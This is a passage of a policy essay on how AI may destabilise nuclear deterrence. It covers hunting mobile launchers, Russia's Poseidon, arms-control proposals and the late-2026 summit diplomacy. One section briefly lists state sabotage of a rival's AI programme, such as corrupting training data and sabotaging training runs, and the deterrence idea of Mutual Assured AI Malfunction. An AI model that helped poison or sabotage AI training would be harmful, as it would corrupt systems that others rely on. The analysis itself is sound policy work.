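There is better evidence that China worries about surveillance in general. The Pentagon thinks China is probably developing jammers specifically for radar satellites. These could hide mobile nuclear launchers, but they would also protect conventional forces in a war over Taiwan, so protecting nuclear weapons is only one of several motives.

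### Dispersal and delegated authority

Keeping launchers constantly on the move would address the fear of being found more directly than building silos would. For China, it would mean no longer storing nearly all warheads away from the missiles, since a dispersed launcher without a warhead cannot retaliate. Crews would drive nuclear weapons around the country every day, which would create more chances for accidents or theft.

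Dispersing warheads would also require trusting the crews who hold them. Xi Jinping has dismissed senior commanders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, in an anti-corruption campaign, and replaced senior officials with officers from the navy and air force. The Pentagon interprets the replacements as a preference for loyal outsiders. A leader who doubts his officers' loyalty would presumably be reluctant to let distant crews keep warheads, and more reluctant still to let them decide when to fire.

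Delegating the decision to launch lets a state retaliate after an attack on its leadership, but not with launchers the enemy has already destroyed. The Soviet Union tried to limit the risk of an unauthorised launch. According to Geist and Lohn, it seems to have rejected a fully automatic version of Perimeter in favour of one that would pass launch authority to field commanders only in an emergency and always leave the final decision to a person.

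### Russia's unusual weapons

Russia's reasons to fear for its mobile missiles predate today's AI. In the late 1980s, an American research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use the AI of the time to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombers to attack Soviet mobile launchers. Geist and Lohn report that Russian military analysts had been arguing in the military press for several years about how vulnerable their forces were, and tended to assume the worst about American technology. They also write that Russia and China "appear to believe" the United States is trying to use AI against their nuclear forces. This is an American interpretation, not an official statement by either country.

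Russia once expected mobile missiles to keep its force safe and planned to scrap its large silo-based ones. Geist and Lohn think anxiety about the mobile missiles helped persuade Russia to develop Sarmat, a large silo-based missile. But a Sarmat silo would probably not survive an attack without active defences, which pushes Russia towards launching early. Russia still has more long-range mobile launchers than silos.

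Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, avoids both missile defences and searches for mobile launchers. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) reports a claimed range of 10,000 kilometres and a maximum depth of 1,000 metres. At about 100 kilometres an hour, a speed Geist and Lohn suggest, it would take about four days to travel that far. That delay makes it a poor weapon for a surprise attack but matters little for retaliation.

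Russia began building the Khabarovsk, the first submarine designed to carry the Poseidon torpedo in regular service, in 2014. It was meant to be ready in 2020, but sea trials began only in August 2026. The submarine can reportedly carry six Poseidons, so an enemy that followed it out of port could threaten all six at once. Geist and Lohn write that Russia probably saw the weapon as a last resort, while Western observers saw it as a doomsday machine. Work on the submarine began too early for current AI to be the reason, and American missile defence explains it at least as well.

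### Sabotaging a rival's AI programme

A state that cannot keep up could try to slow its rival down. Pimpale lists disrupting the supply chain, corrupting training data and sabotaging training runs. He thinks physical attacks on data centres or researchers would probably start a war.

The main difficulty with sabotage is timing. Pimpale points out that it works only before the rival has trained AI good enough to secure its lead. At that stage the threatened state has the least evidence that there is anything to fear. Delaying the rival also helps only if the threatened state uses the time. In the earlier example of a radar constellation built in a year with AI, the threatened state was exposed for 12 months, so sabotage would have to delay the project by a year to prevent that exposure.

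Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, shows that sabotage can set back a programme without ending it. Replacement centrifuges have to be manufactured, whereas a company can restart a damaged AI training run from a saved copy.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have proposed that states deter one another from racing for dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage the projects of any state that tries. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It requires rivals to judge one another's progress fairly accurately, and a mistake could lead to an attack on a harmless project.

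### Proposed remedies

The remedy with the most official support is human control over nuclear weapons, which China and the United States agreed on in November 2024. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Scharre and Depp call that agreement a valuable first step. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls for a binding commitment by all the major nuclear powers and for technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI from causing nuclear escalation. Kimball also urges states to give up plans for prompt retaliation.

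Keeping humans in control of nuclear launches would not limit the use of AI to search for a rival's launchers. Scharre and Depp say that AI for nuclear operations is a low priority at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. But using AI for intelligence analysis might reveal where a rival's weapons are.

Other measures would restrain the search more directly:

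- **Submarines.** A navy could promise not to follow missile submarines in peacetime or enter their home waters. A rival would have trouble checking this, because attack submarines are built to hide, and the United States would want the same waters open to it in a conventional war.
- **Satellites.** States could agree to keep their spacecraft a set distance from one another's early-warning satellites. The Pentagon says that one Chinese satellite has repeatedly approached other countries' spacecraft in high orbit, where China also keeps its own warning satellites. Both sides therefore have something to protect.
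- **Sensors and interceptors.** A treaty could cap radar satellites or space-based interceptors, which other states can count. Some of RAND's participants thought sensors would be easier to control than AI itself. A cap would not stop better software from getting more out of the satellites that remained, and governments also want them for conventional war.
- **Bases.** Geist and Lohn suggest keeping certain weapons away from a rival's launchers. In their model, three large warheads fired from ten minutes away could cover one mobile launcher. With a 30-minute flight, the launcher could be anywhere in an area nine times as large.

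A state can also review its own nuclear systems for faults, false alarms and openings for hackers without waiting for a treaty. Congress ordered an independent review of this kind in the American defence bill for 2022. Talks between AI and nuclear experts are similarly easy to arrange. In July 2026 a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear specialists jointly appealed from Rome for governments and AI developers to act. Experts can tell one another what AI can and can't do, although a government may not believe reassurance from a rival's experts.

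### Would the leading state sign?

Pimpale doubts that a treaty limiting satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research would appeal to the leading country, which would give up an advantage while only the weaker side gained. He argues that arms control has worked only when both sides made similar sacrifices.

The leader has something to gain too, because a frightened rival that adopts launch on warning could destroy the leader's cities by mistake. Geist and Lohn thought this kind of self-interest might persuade states to cooperate despite their distrust. The leader would also give up less than Pimpale's argument suggests if it could never test its ability to disarm the rival, or if it expected its lead to last only months.

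States can also trade different kinds of concessions. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, although American technology was probably ahead. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers, which the Soviet Union was then building faster. Each side got something from the other, which partly supports Pimpale. Today China or Russia would need to offer something the United States wanted, such as limits on new warheads. None of these replies would sway a government convinced that it could soon disarm its rival safely.

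### Arms control in late 2026

No treaty now limits American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, and neither country is negotiating one. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing New START's main limits after it expired. His administration wants a new agreement that includes China. China suspended its arms-control consultations with the United States in April 2024, though it still notifies Russia of some missile launches.

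Trump, Putin and Xi discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their joint statement, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but does not mention AI, satellites, submarines or missile defence. The leaders set no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

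The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well, but that the summit might bring a detailed discussion closer. The Russian newspaper Kommersant also reported that he thought it would be rash to treat security as a matter of nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapons were appearing.

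Kimball proposes that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France freeze the size of their nuclear forces while they negotiate. This would slow the build-up that fear encourages. But China would be freezing a stockpile about a sixth the size of the American one, and the freeze would not limit the satellites and software used to find its launchers. China could still dig tunnels and build decoys, which may protect its missiles more than extra warheads would.
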